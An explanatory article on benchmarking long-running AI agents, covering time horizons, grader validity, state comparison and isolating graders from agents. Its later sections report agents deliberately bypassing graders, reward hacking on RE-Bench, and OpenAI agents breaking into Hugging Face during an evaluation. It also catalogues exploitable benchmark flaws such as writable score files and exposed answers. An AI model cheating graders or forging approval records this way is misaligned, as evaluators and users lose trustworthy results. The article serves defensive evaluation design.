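# When benchmark results for long-running AI agents support claims about deployment

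## What does a score on a long agent task tell us?

An AI agent is a language model together with the software that lets it call tools and act over many steps. It can open a folder, read the files in it, choose what to do next and carry on like this for hours, whereas a chatbot answers a question and stops. Developers measure agents on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for deciding whether an attempt succeeded. Buyers look at the resulting score, usually the percentage of tasks completed, when they decide whether to give an agent real work. How useful the score is to them depends on how well the benchmark is built and what they want to conclude from it.

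Suppose the owner of a mailbox with 4,000 messages wants an agent to file the invoices, gather the correspondence with each client and identify messages that could be deleted. The agent must not delete anything without her approval. A run is one attempt at this task, from start to stop. The harness is the software around the model that passes it the results of its tool calls, manages its context (the text the model can take into account at one time) and stops the run. The environment is whatever the agent can read and change, here the messages, the folders and perhaps the address book. The task state is the contents of that environment at a given moment. If the agent reports that it filed 300 invoices but the folder holds 280, the task state includes 280 filed invoices. The trajectory is the ordered record of everything the agent read, wrote and called during the run. The grader, which may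 be a program, another model or a person, decides whether the run succeeded. A score is usually the share of runs that passed, averaged over the tasks.

That share measures a model and a harness together, under set limits. Suppose one harness holds back every delete command until the owner clicks "approve", while another sends delete commands straight to the mail server. The same model can destroy messages without the owner's approval only in the second harness. Limits also affect the result. If the harness stops a run after an hour with 1,500 messages still unsorted, the agent fails, though it might have passed with three hours. METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley that measures AI capabilities, describes its practice in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Its staff try a new model on a small development set, choose a harness for it (they say "scaffold"), and adjust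 the harness to remove spurious failures. Only then do they start the scored runs, each with a cap on time and on tokens, the units of text a model processes. UIUC Kang Lab's *Agentic Benchmark Checklist v1*, a list of questions for people who build or use such benchmarks, includes a question about whether the benchmark specifies what it evaluates, a model or an agent framework.

The tasks in long-task benchmarks vary considerably, though none of those described here is much like handling email. In ProgramBench, the agent receives a working program and its documentation and must write source code that behaves the same way. In PaperBench, it must replicate the experiments of a machine-learning paper from scratch. In the benchmark of *Automating ML for Science* (2026), it tries to improve on a published machine-learning result on a scientific problem without seeing the final test data. METR's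 suite has 228 tasks, which *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) breaks down into 157 tasks in software, machine learning, cybersecurity and reasoning from the HCAST collection, five research-engineering problems from RE-Bench, and 66 software actions that take a person less than a minute. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) describes eight-hour tasks, one of which is to make a program for testing trading strategies thirty times faster by writing custom code for the graphics processor.

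### Why length matters

Suppose a task takes 100 steps, each step succeeds with probability 0.99 independently of the others, and a single failure makes the whole task fail. The agent then completes the task with probability 0.99^100, or about 0.37. More generally, if each step succeeds with probability p, the chance of completing t steps is p^t. The number of steps at which success falls to a chosen rate s is therefore ln(s)/ln(p), as Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) show in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. For a 50% success rate, a step accuracy of 0.99 gives 69 steps and 0.999 gives 693. An improvement from 0.99 to 0.999 would hardly show on a test of single steps, but it makes the task an agent can complete half the time ten times longer.

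If the agent makes one decision for each of the 4,000 messages in the mailbox, and the owner wants a 99% chance of no wrongful deletions, the agent can make at most about one such error per 400,000 decisions on average.

The calculation is better as a warning than as a forecast, partly because it leaves out repair. An agent that misfiles an invoice may notice it when it next lists the folder, and move it back. If the agent catches half of its slips in time, the 0.37 becomes 0.61, and if it catches nine in ten, it becomes 0.90. There is some evidence that agents have become better at repair. Kwa and colleagues read 31 failed runs by an agent built on a 2023 version of GPT-4 and 32 by one built on o1, a later OpenAI model. Repeating an action that had already failed accounted for 12 of GPT-4's failures and 2 of o1's. The comparison is loose, since o1 was failing on harder tasks and half of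 its failures came from giving up too early. Some mistakes also can't be repaired, such as deleting a message that the mail server then erases permanently.

The steps are also not independent. Sinha and colleagues gave models a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers. At each turn the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total, so the task needed no planning or outside knowledge. All but the smallest models got the first turn right nearly every time. Yet by turn 15, the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of having made no errors. The researchers then rewrote the models' earlier answers so that a chosen share of them was wrong. Accuracy at turn 100 fell as that share rose, and even with no errors in the history it was lower than at the start. Earlier errors did not have this effect on models that reason in writing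 before they answer, and GPT-5 in that mode carried out more than 2,100 steps in a single turn.

Those results come from 2025 models doing sums, so they are not a reliable guide to current error rates. But an agent handling email could show the same dependence between errors. If it mistakes a client for an advertiser on message 40, it may treat the next 200 messages from that client as advertising too. At the same average error rate, errors that cluster this way leave more runs with no errors and make the bad runs much worse than independent errors would. An average over steps cannot show whether errors are clustered or independent.

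### The time horizon

Steps are an awkward unit of task length because two agents may divide the same work into very different numbers of them. METR instead measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled human. An agent's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate.

To find it, METR pays professionals to attempt the tasks and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the length of each task. For some tasks it relies on estimates, including most of the longest: METR (2026) had measured times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. The agent then makes about six runs at every task. METR fits a logistic curve to the results, with success on one side and the logarithm of human time on the other. Rearranged, the curve in Kwa and colleagues' paper is

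P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the human time for the task, and h and β are numbers fitted for each agent. When t equals h the probability is one half, so h is the 50% horizon; β sets how steeply success falls on either side of it. Working in logarithms means that each doubling of task length counts as the same increase in difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested that assumption on METR's data for 26 AI systems, and it fails in one stretch. Between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, tasks hardly get harder for the systems at all. A rise in the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller achievement than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold.

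A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the agent works alone. METR finds that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The 50% success rate at the horizon is an average across tasks, and the agent's chance of success on a particular task can be much higher or lower. An agent built on GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on roughly a third of the tasks between 90 minutes and 3 hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If a buyer's work resembles the tasks on which the agent always fails, running it again will not help.

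Few people would let an agent handle their mailbox if it succeeded only half the time, and horizons are much shorter at higher success rates. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that this happens because an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute that the task would take a person. The 50% horizon is then a half-life, as in radioactive decay. The 80% horizon should be about a third as long, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. Ord judged by eye that his curve fitted METR's data about as well as the logistic curve, and he asked for a proper statistical comparison.

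The two curves diverge at the high success rates a careful buyer needs. For an agent with a 50% horizon of two hours and an 80% horizon of 24 minutes, the logistic curve gives a 99% horizon of 35 seconds, while Ord's curve, based on the same 50% horizon, gives 105 seconds. METR does not publish 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more tasks, and very short ones. Even its 50% figures have wide margins of error.

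METR counts a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because different people could solve them in parallel. Tidying the mailbox is mostly similar, since it involves thousands of decisions that take a person a few seconds each. These decisions form a single long task only because they must be consistent with each other, for example by using the same set of folders and applying the same deletion rule to message 3,900 as to message 1. An agent could have a horizon of many hours on software tasks and still fail to keep applying that rule.

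### What has to hold between the score and the work

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) presents the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which is based on two conditions. Task validity means that an agent can solve a task if and only if it has the capability the benchmark is meant to measure. Outcome validity means that a positive result from the grader indicates success.

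The mailbox task shows how each condition can fail. Task validity fails if a run passes whenever no message has disappeared without approval, because an agent that does nothing would pass without showing any skill. Something similar happened in τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, where an agent that returned empty responses passed 38% of the airline tasks, more than a working agent built on GPT-4o. Outcome validity fails if the grader reads the agent's closing summary ("all invoices filed") and never checks the folder. The two conditions can be hard to separate. Zhu and colleagues' paper treats the empty-response problem as a failure of task validity, but their website, *Establishing Best Practices for Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, gives τ-bench full marks for task validity and deducts the points from outcome validity. For a buyer, the label matters less than knowing that somebody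 tested the benchmark with an agent that does nothing.

A benchmark can meet both conditions and still be a poor guide to a particular job, so a deployment claim also needs external validity, meaning that results on the test carry over to the real work. At METR, Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as limited resources or an environment that changes during the work, and agents did worse on messier tasks of the same length. They also tested agents on a small set of code changes from METR's own software. Outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to make these changes as the people who maintained the code, and the agents' results matched what the contractors' times would predict. A horizon in hours is thus closer to the time a newcomer would take than to the time someone who knows the job would take. An agent working in a mailbox, for example, has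 to work out which "Anna" is the accountant, which the mailbox's owner already knows.

More recent evidence supports the same conclusion, though less precisely. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review. One open-ended task was to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the models' designs useful. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that figures from inside OpenAI and Google show agents managing far shorter tasks in real research than the charts suggest. Much of his comparison is with extrapolations of METR's chart, so it is stronger evidence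 against the forecasts than against the measured horizons. But his explanation, that automatic scoring favours clear-cut tasks, applies to nearly every benchmark of this kind.

### A deployment claim, written out

A deployment claim is a statement that a given agent, with given permissions, will do given work within a stated error rate. It should also include the cost of an error, since without that nobody can judge whether the rate is low enough. For the mailbox agent, with invented figures, it might run:

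> The agent is a named version of a model in a named version of a harness, with at most six hours and a fixed token budget per run. It sorts personal mailboxes of up to 4,000 messages, mostly in English, into folders the owner has already set up. It can read, label and move messages and propose deletions, but it may delete a message only after the owner approves. It deletes anything without approval in no more than 1 run in 1,000. It leaves no more than 40 messages in the wrong folder in at least 95 runs in 100. A misfiled message takes the owner a few minutes to find. An unapproved deletion costs her $500 on average, and she cannot get the message back.

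At the stated limit, unapproved deletions cost an average of only 50 cents per run, but if 10,000 owners each used the agent once, about ten would permanently lose something.

The claim has two error rates because one error does much more harm than the other, and a single pass rate would combine them. Two agents might each pass 95% of runs on a mailbox benchmark, but one fails by leaving 60 messages in the wrong folders and the other by emptying a folder of contracts. They have the same score, but only the first could meet the claim.

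## How can a benchmark check that the work was really done?

The most direct way is to compare the environment before the run with the environment after it. Suppose one part of the mailbox job is to archive 600 newsletters. The benchmark's software saves a copy of the mailbox before the agent starts and another after it stops, then lists every item that differs between them. Write S₀(x) for the value of an item x before the run, such as the folder that holds message 212, and S₁(x) for its value afterwards, with "absent" as the value of anything that does not exist. The set of changes is then

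D = {(x, S₀(x), S₁(x)) : S₀(x) ≠ S₁(x)}

Before any agent attempts the task, its author writes down two more sets. R contains the changes the task requires, here 600 moves from the inbox to the archive. A contains every change the task allows, which means all of R plus harmless extras such as marking a newsletter as read. The run passes if

R ⊆ D ⊆ A

In words, every required change happened, and nothing outside the allowed set did.

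Suppose the agent archives 590 of the 600 newsletters and deletes three other messages. A grader that checks only the goal reports 98%. The check on all changes fails the run because ten moves are missing and three deletions lie outside A. The owner might not mind the ten missing moves. The deployment claim above allows 40 messages in the wrong folder, and the benchmark could do the same by letting up to 40 members of R be missing from D, but the run would still fail because of the three deletions.

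In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) built 507 business tasks in which agents process refunds, change bookings and update insurance claims for a simulated user. After each run, their software extracts the side effects and applies a set of yes-or-no checks to them and to the final state. A run must pass every check to succeed. The best agent, built on Claude Opus 5, passed 66.5% of its runs. Many failed runs ended normally after tool calls that had worked. In about a tenth of the failures, averaged over 14 models, the agent successfully changed the records but left them wrong, for example by updating the wrong one. Sometimes the agent still reported success.

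Graders that read only what the agent writes will miss failures such as invalid writes and missing files. *STAGE-Claw* (2026) tested this with two models by replacing the real changes in each task with text that described them. Both models scored higher on the text version, which could not expose these failures.

Software that compares states can only find changes in what it copied. If it copies only the mail folders, it will miss a filter that the agent created to delete tomorrow's mail. It will also find differences that don't matter. Mail programs give every new draft a random identifier, so no two correct runs end in exactly the same state. *AgentSkiller* (2026) describes one remedy, which is to compare the agent's changes with a reference solution's changes instead of comparing the two final states. In *VeriEvolve* (2026), a program removes known artefacts of the environment from both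 states before comparing them, and only differences that relate to the task's instructions can lead to new checks.

An agent may also make changes that nobody considered when writing the task. The formula above rejects these changes, so it may fail an agent that did something harmless, but a grader that ignored them might pass an agent that did unexpected damage. Rejecting them is the safer default for a mailbox full of contracts, and the task's author can add harmless changes to A as they turn up.

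### What other graders get wrong

Many benchmarks grade something that is easier to check than the environment, such as the agent's final answer. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) re-examined 150 runs that five benchmarks had recorded as failures. The agent had actually succeeded in 16 of them, the task was broken in another 7, and 5 were unclear. WebArena, a set of website tasks whose grader works partly by matching answers against stored text, had wrongly failed 5 of the 23 runs sampled from it. In one of these, the agent had correctly listed the five book recommendations it was supposed to find.

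Graders that check state made mistakes too. On OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks, 8 of 57 recorded failures were valid solutions that the graders wrongly rejected. In terms of the formula, the sets were too narrow. The researchers found no such errors in 24 failures from WorkArena, whose grader checks records in a business application, but with so few runs the true error rate could be as high as 12%.

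If an agent passes 60% of a benchmark's runs and the grader is wrong about one recorded failure in ten, the corrected score is 64%. This assumes the grader never passes a run it should fail. Dong and colleagues sampled only failures, so their audit cannot show how often the grader wrongly passes a run.

An agent that does nothing scored 38% on τ-bench's airline tasks. The benchmark's grader looks for expected phrases in the agent's replies and compares the final database with the expected one, according to *AI Agent Benchmarks are Broken*, a blog post by ddkang that introduces the Agentic Benchmark Checklist. If a customer asks for a refund that the airline's rules forbid, the correct result is an unchanged database, so an agent that does nothing passes.

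Coding benchmarks usually run tests on the code the agent wrote. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real issues from open-source Python projects, and its tests come from the code changes that originally fixed them. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of these problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and 59.4% had serious flaws in the tests or the description. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests were too narrow. One test imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that isn't in the task's description, so a correct fix that used any other name would fail. In 18.8%, the tests were too broad. One problem described a single bug in a mathematical function, but its tests covered three.

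OpenAI chose problems on which a strong model often failed, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. Still, the 82 flawed problems make up at least 16% of the benchmark's 500. They can also distort scores by favoring a model that saw the original fix during training, because it may know the name the test requires. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in its written reasoning for one of them, it recalled the required parameter from the project's release notes. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise*, some tests are too strict because developers wrote them to check one particular change, not to accept every correct solution.

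Tests can also be too lenient. ddkang reports that the rankings of 24% of the agents changed when the checklist's developers added tests to SWE-bench Verified. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) compares test results with the judgement of maintainers, the people who decide what goes into real software. Four maintainers of three projects reviewed 296 pull requests (proposed code changes) written by AI agents and 47 human fixes that the projects had already accepted, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written each one. They approved only 68% of the human fixes, so METR divided the agents' approval rates by 0.68. The adjusted rates were about 24 percentage points below the automated scores, and the unadjusted rates were 35 points below.

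Some rejections concerned only style, but in others the code broke something else or did not fix the bug. The agents had a single attempt, whereas human developers usually revise their work after a review, and the newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR therefore does not present the gap as a limit on what agents can do. But a buyer who takes a 60% score to mean that 60% of the changes would be usable will overestimate how many are.

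Some work can't be checked by looking something up or running a program. Someone has to judge whether a reply to a client is appropriate, for example, and a benchmark with thousands of runs will probably use a model to do it. Model judges make odd mistakes. WebArena's accepted "45 + 8 minutes" as the length of a route when the correct answer was 63 minutes. XLANG Lab's *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of 108 computer tasks that take a person a median of 1.6 hours, uses model judges sparingly. They account for 11.53% of the total score and no more than half of the score on any task. Each judge answers a list of yes-or-no questions, and the developers accepted its prompt only if the judge could reliably tell correct results from similar incorrect ones. A model could reasonably judge whether the mailbox agent's summary is clear, but whether a message still exists should be left to a program,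 which can check it directly.

### Two calibration runs for every task

Benchmark developers can catch many of these errors before they test a real agent. They can check that a null agent, which does nothing, fails the task and that an oracle solver, which carries out a known correct solution, passes it. Fu, Drabla and colleagues (2026), in *Incident-Arena*, applied both checks to each of their 20 tasks, in which an agent must repair a fault in running business software. They also looked for both checks in 12 related benchmarks and found them in none, although some developers may have run the checks without reporting them.

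The oracle run finds impossible tasks. One OSWorld task involved the computer's battery level, but the virtual machine had no battery data, so no agent could have completed it. Repeating the oracle run from time to time is useful because working tasks can break. Some of OSWorld's graders looked for page elements that the websites had since removed, and ddkang estimates that this understated agents' performance by 28 percentage points.

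The null run would have exposed the airline tasks in τ-bench that an agent can pass by doing nothing. These tasks are still worth having, because an agent should know when to refuse a refund, but the grader has to require more than an unchanged database. *From Evidence to Action* (Lin, Cao and colleagues, 2026) includes 175 cases in which the right decision is to do nothing. The agent passes only if it first looks up the facts that justify that decision, so a null agent fails. In the mailbox, the equivalent would be a folder in which no message should be moved. The agent would have to open the messages and report that none qualified.

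Both runs take little effort, but they test only two outcomes. A grader that only counts archived newsletters would fail the null agent and pass the oracle, but miss the three deletions. To catch this, the benchmark's author can delete one message from the oracle's final mailbox and confirm that the grader now fails it. The author can also make a harmless change to the oracle's mailbox and confirm that it still passes. The system in *VeriEvolve* automatically builds pairs of this kind, in which only one state contains a single suspect difference and everything unrelated is the same.

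People and agents find further gaps by attempting the task. For *OSWorld 2.0*, two people completed every task, and then several strong agents tried it while the developers looked for solutions the graders were not designed to handle. As an example of what such checks can find, the developers describe a task that asks for the shortest walking route. If the grader checks only the places along the way, an agent can earn credit for a driving route. Agents that deliberately look for such gaps, or tamper with the grader, are a separate problem.

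### When the final state is not enough

Suppose an agent must get the owner's approval before deleting emails, and 50 old advertisements are missing from her mailbox at the end of a run. The final mailbox is the same whether she approved the deletion beforehand or the agent asked only afterwards, so a benchmark needs a record of what happened, and in what order, to check whether the agent followed her rule.

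Lin and colleagues' benchmark, SafeActBench, scores the whole trajectory in 570 of its 656 cases. For each action that changes something, the task's author lists the facts the agent must have established beforehand. An action a counts as supported under the following condition:

Supported(a) ⇔ every fact required for a was established before a

The facts that support an action must be about the target of that action. If the agent reads that charge C1 is a duplicate and then refunds charge C2, the refund is unsupported, even if both charges are for the same amount and C2 is also a duplicate. Similarly, the owner's approval to delete one advertisement does not cover deleting another. A program checks this by replaying the trajectory, so no model is needed to infer the agent's reasoning.

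Results from Lin and colleagues suggest that agents are better at recognising a justified action than at preparing one. They showed an agent built on Claude Opus 5 proposed actions and asked whether to allow, block or postpone each one. The agent was right in 97.7% of cases. When the same agent had to gather the evidence itself and then take one correct action, it succeeded in 60.3%. The two tests used different cases, so the gap is only a rough measure of the difference in ability. When the agents they tested failed, it was often because they acted too early or gave up before completing the investigation. Once an agent had the evidence, it usually carried out a single action correctly.

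A grader can also require milestones, which are states the run must pass through. The mailbox agent might have to produce a list of proposed deletions before it deletes anything. But each milestone may rule out a good way of doing the work, and researchers disagree about how far to go. Li and colleagues dropped tasks whose checks depended on the sequence of tool calls. *AgentSkiller* compares the agent's tool calls with those of a reference solution but accepts independent calls in any order. A sensible rule is to require a milestone only where the owner would object to its absence. She would object to a missing approval but wouldn't care whether the agent sorted the invoices before the newsletters.

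A grader can miss a failure by checking too soon. *Incident-Arena* requires a repair to keep working under fresh traffic for three minutes after the agent finishes. Its grader also restarts the affected service or triggers the fault again, because some repairs disappear when that happens. A mailbox grader could likewise wait for the mail program to synchronise with the server, then check whether the archived newsletters have reappeared in the inbox.

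These checks only cover problems the benchmark's author foresaw. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, argue that someone also has to read the trajectories. Their examples include scores that were too high because agents had found the answers online, and scores that were too low because the grader was too strict about small numerical differences. They also found errors and ambiguities in the airline tasks of τ-bench, the same tasks that were too easy for an agent that did nothing. These flaws had lowered the rate at which leading agents succeeded in all five of five attempts by nearly 50%.

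Reading hundreds of steps per run takes a lot of time, and models can't yet fully replace people. When Dong and colleagues had two models label their 150 failed runs, the models disagreed about the verdict or the type of failure in 74 of them, and people had to settle those cases. Models may be more useful for picking out suspicious runs than for deciding what went wrong. People should also read a sample of the runs that passed, since only those can be false passes.

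### Frozen and live environments

A frozen environment is a copy that starts every run in the same state, which makes scores comparable, but somebody has to build it. *OSWorld 2.0* recreates 31 websites, including email and banking services, because live sites change their layout, block automated visitors and cannot be reset. A live environment avoids that work and looks more like real use, but tasks break without warning. AssistantBench sends agents to the open web, and 5 of the 23 failures that Dong and colleagues sampled from it came from broken tasks. In one run, a search engine returned an error and the agent then ran into a test meant to block bots.

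A frozen copy also leaves out the changes other people make while the agent works, which matter in most jobs. While the agent sorts the mailbox, a client may write to say that yesterday's invoice was wrong. A benchmark can script such events. In 10 of the tasks in *OSWorld 2.0*, the situation changes during the run, for instance because a new email arrives. *EnvOS* (2026) describes tests in which a clinic appointment moves to another location, or an insurance limit changes before the agent works out a payment. If the change comes before the agent has read the old value, the run does not test whether the agent notices that its information is out of date. The benchmark's software therefore has to confirm that the intended change happened at the intended point and altered nothing else.

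Changes made by others also complicate the comparison of states. If 30 new messages arrive during the run, D contains 30 changes that the agent did not make, and a strict grader would fail the run. If the messages are scripted, the benchmark's designer can add them to A in advance. On a live mailbox, the grader needs a log that shows which account made each change.

### Partial credit and all-or-nothing scores

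A long task can fail because of one small omission at the end, so some benchmarks award partial credit. If sᵢ is the share of the available credit an agent earns on task i, between 0 and 1, and there are N tasks, then the two scores reported for OSWorld 2.0 in *RSIAgent* (2026) are

Partial = 100 × (s₁ + … + s_N) / N

Binary = 100 × (number of tasks with sᵢ = 1) / N

Partial scores and completion rates can give very different impressions of an agent. *OSWorld 2.0* has an average of 27 checkpoints per task. In June 2026 the best agent, built on Claude Opus 4.8, had a partial score of 54.8% but completed only 20.6% of the tasks, so it earned about 43% of the credit on average on the tasks it did not complete. The choice of score can also change which agent looks better. GPT-5.5 had a slightly higher partial score than Claude Opus 4.7 (49.5% against 48.9%) but completed fewer tasks (13.0% against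 18.2%).

Partial credit helps developers see progress long before an agent finishes a whole task. Its value to a buyer depends on whether someone can easily finish the work. A mailbox with 590 of 600 newsletters archived is nearly as useful as a fully sorted one, but an expense claim missing only the bank account cannot be paid.

Averaging is risky when some of the checkpoints concern harm. If "no unapproved deletions" is one of 27 equally weighted checkpoints, an agent that empties a folder of contracts without approval loses less than 4% of the credit for it. Fu and colleagues avoid this by checking separately whether the repair worked and whether it was safe, and a run must pass both checks. The mailbox benchmark could similarly give partial credit for filing, but none to a run that deletes something without approval.

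## How can the grader be kept out of the agent's reach?

Suppose a benchmark runs the mailbox task on a single machine. One folder holds the test mailbox. Another holds the grading program, the author's list of the 600 newsletters to archive, and the harness's log of the owner's approvals. An agent that can run commands on this machine can open both folders. It could look up which messages to archive in the list, or delete a contract and then add an approval to the log. Both runs would pass, but in deployment the agent would have no such list, and the owner would know what she had approved.

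Researchers call it reward hacking when an agent raises its score without doing the intended task. The main defence is evaluator isolation, which means keeping the grader, the answers and the logs where the agent cannot read or alter them.

### Why an instruction is not enough

On a hard task, an agent may be able to pass much faster by exploiting the grader than by doing the work. *SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) set agents 20 software tasks, such as writing a C compiler, that would each take an expert an estimated 40 to 400 hours. If the expected output is somewhere on the machine, an agent might find it in minutes, and the agents had between two and ten hours per run to look.

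The researchers tested 13 combinations of model and harness in 1,300 runs and used a model to check every trajectory for signs of cheating. In 13.8% of the runs, the agent took at least one step towards a shortcut. In 10.2% (132 runs), it submitted work that contained a deliberate bypass of the grader. The benchmark's defences caught all 132, and none earned credit, so the 10.2% is a rate of attempts and does not show that cheating inflated the scores. It is a lower bound, since the audit could only find bypasses that left a trace. Among the models with 200 runs each, the rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 26.0% for GPT-5.5.

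Whether an agent hacks its reward may depend as much on what it can see as on which model it uses. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR found reward hacking in 30.4% of o3's runs on RE-Bench but only 0.7% on HCAST. One possible reason is that the agent could see the scoring function on RE-Bench.

Telling an agent not to cheat is not enough, because an agent with access to the grader's files can open them whatever its instructions say. Isolation therefore has to be "structural rather than instructional", as Trashchenkov (2026) puts it in *Power Systems Agent Benchmark*. The UK's AI Security Institute gave five models from OpenAI and Anthropic cybersecurity tasks with clear rules, and all five tried to get around the rules, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried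 to cheat*. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. METR's investigation concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked.

Instructions are still worth writing because they define what counts as cheating, which people need to know when they review the trajectories. They may also make cheating rarer, since METR (2026) believes that the wording of prompts and task instructions can influence how often a model cheats.

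### Flaws that recur

*Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces BenchJack, a tool that searches benchmarks for ways to get an unearned score. It directs a coding agent to read the benchmark's code, list the places where the grader relies on something the tested agent controls, and confirm the problem by obtaining a score without doing the tasks. Applied to ten popular benchmarks, BenchJack found 219 flaws and reached near-perfect scores on nine without solving any tasks. These results show what an agent could do, but not how many published scores are wrong.

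The researchers sorted the flaws into eight classes. In one, the agent and the grader share an environment, and in another, the grader computes its verdict from output the agent can influence. Each was a major flaw in four of the ten benchmarks, and the two often occur together. SWE-bench Verified, for example, applies the agent's code change inside a container (a sealed-off software environment) and runs the tests in the same container. The harness restores the original test files but leaves other files the agent has created, and it reads the verdict from output that those files can affect. In FrontierSWE, another coding benchmark, the grader leaves the final score in a directory the agent could write to during the run.

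Some benchmarks also store the answers where the agent can find them. NetArena, which tests agents on managing computer networks, published all 5,000 questions and answers for one of its applications in a public code repository. An agent with internet access could read those answers even if the grader ran on another machine. The task's own files can also contain answers. The developers of IQuest-Coder-V1 claimed that the model scored 81.4% on SWE-bench, but the model had copied roughly a quarter of its correct answers from the fixes in the projects' stored history.

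Executing text that the agent wrote is a more serious fault. In AgentBench, a collection of tests for general-purpose agents, the grader for one group of tasks runs some answers as program code when it should only read them as data, so an agent's answer can do anything the grader can do. The same tasks ran with administrator rights and access to the controls of the host machine, although they needed neither. Wang and colleagues classify excessive permissions separately because such permissions rarely break a benchmark by themselves but make its other flaws more dangerous.

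The remaining three classes concern how the grader judges the work. WebArena inserts the agent's answer into a model judge's instructions without marking where the answer begins and ends. Some of its other checks accept any answer that contains the expected word. When the grader in MLE-bench, a machine-learning benchmark, crashes on a submission, the software does not record a failure. Running a null agent catches some of these faults, but not those that depend on a cleverly chosen answer.

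The number of flaws is a poor guide to how much they matter. Most of the 219 flaws affected either one task or every task in the benchmark, and a single flaw that affects every task can make the whole score meaningless.

### An isolated run, step by step

The agent and the grader should share only the finished work. This separation avoids most of these flaws, and it takes seven steps for the mailbox benchmark.

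The harness first builds a clean environment that contains the 4,000 messages but not the answers, which are the author's lists of required and allowed changes. The author also has to look for less obvious copies of the answers, such as in old versions of files or on a public web page. The agent's account should have only the permissions the task needs. Generating new cases for each round of testing also protects the answers. Trashchenkov's benchmark of 41 kinds of power-engineering problem does this by redrawing the numbers in each problem from a private random seed. Anyone can read how the generator works, but nobody can predict its cases without the seed. Trashchenkov publishes only summary results for these cases, since an agent's recorded solution would give away the answer. A mailbox generator could vary the senders, the dates and the newsletters to archive.

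When the agent finishes or runs out of time, the harness stops it and any background programs it started. Otherwise the mailbox could keep changing while the grader reads it. In Fu and colleagues' benchmark, where agents repair running business software, the harness tells the agent's process to stop at the time limit and forces it to stop two minutes later. The three-minute check on the repair begins only after that.

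The harness then copies out only the declared product, which is what the task asked the agent to deliver. For a coding task, this could be the source files the agent was supposed to change. For the mailbox, the mail server itself exports the messages, folders and filters. Copying only the product protects the grader from other files the agent may have left behind. Some products can't be copied. Fu and colleagues have to check the repaired software where it is running, so their isolation depends on stopping the agent and never having given it access to the grading secrets.

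To protect the verdict, grading happens on a separate machine that holds the answers and a fresh copy of the grading program. The grader reads the agent's export as data and never executes it. If the export is malformed, the grader marks the run as failed and moves on to the next.

The grader is harder to isolate in coding benchmarks, because testing the agent's code means running it. Moving the tests to a new machine does not help much if the agent's code still runs in the same process as the tests, since it can change what they report. It is safer to run the code in a disposable container, send it inputs from outside, and compare its outputs with expected answers that never enter the container.

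Throughout the run, the harness records every tool call somewhere the agent cannot write. In the mailbox, the service that shows the owner the "approve" button should also record her decisions, so that the agent can read an approval but cannot create one. Otherwise, the agent could forge the evidence used to check for unapproved deletions. Fu and colleagues give their agents a read-only interface for searching the system's logs but block direct access to the log storage.

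Benchmarks often run many agents at once, and these runs also need to be isolated from one another. Each run should have its own mailbox and accounts, with no shared folder or network connection to the others. If one agent could leave the answers where 99 others would find them, the results would no longer come from 100 independent attempts.

Finally, the harness destroys the environment and resets the grader, so that nothing from one run can affect the next. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, where the grader's state persisted and created a loophole. Resetting can matter within a run too. In a timing test the paper examines, the harness used the same inputs for the warm-up and the measurement, so a program could save its results during the warm-up and then be timed only on looking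 them up.

### How an exposed answer changes a score

An agent may never open an exposed answer, or may read it and make no use of it. Shao and colleagues therefore say that a score is misleading only if the benchmark exposed something, this affected the result, and the grader gave credit for it. When the same task can also be run without the shortcut, they measure the inflation as

G = S_exploit − S_intended

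where S_exploit is the score with the shortcut and S_intended is the score without it. If a mailbox agent scores 0.95 when the author's list is readable and 0.60 after the author removes it, G is 0.35.

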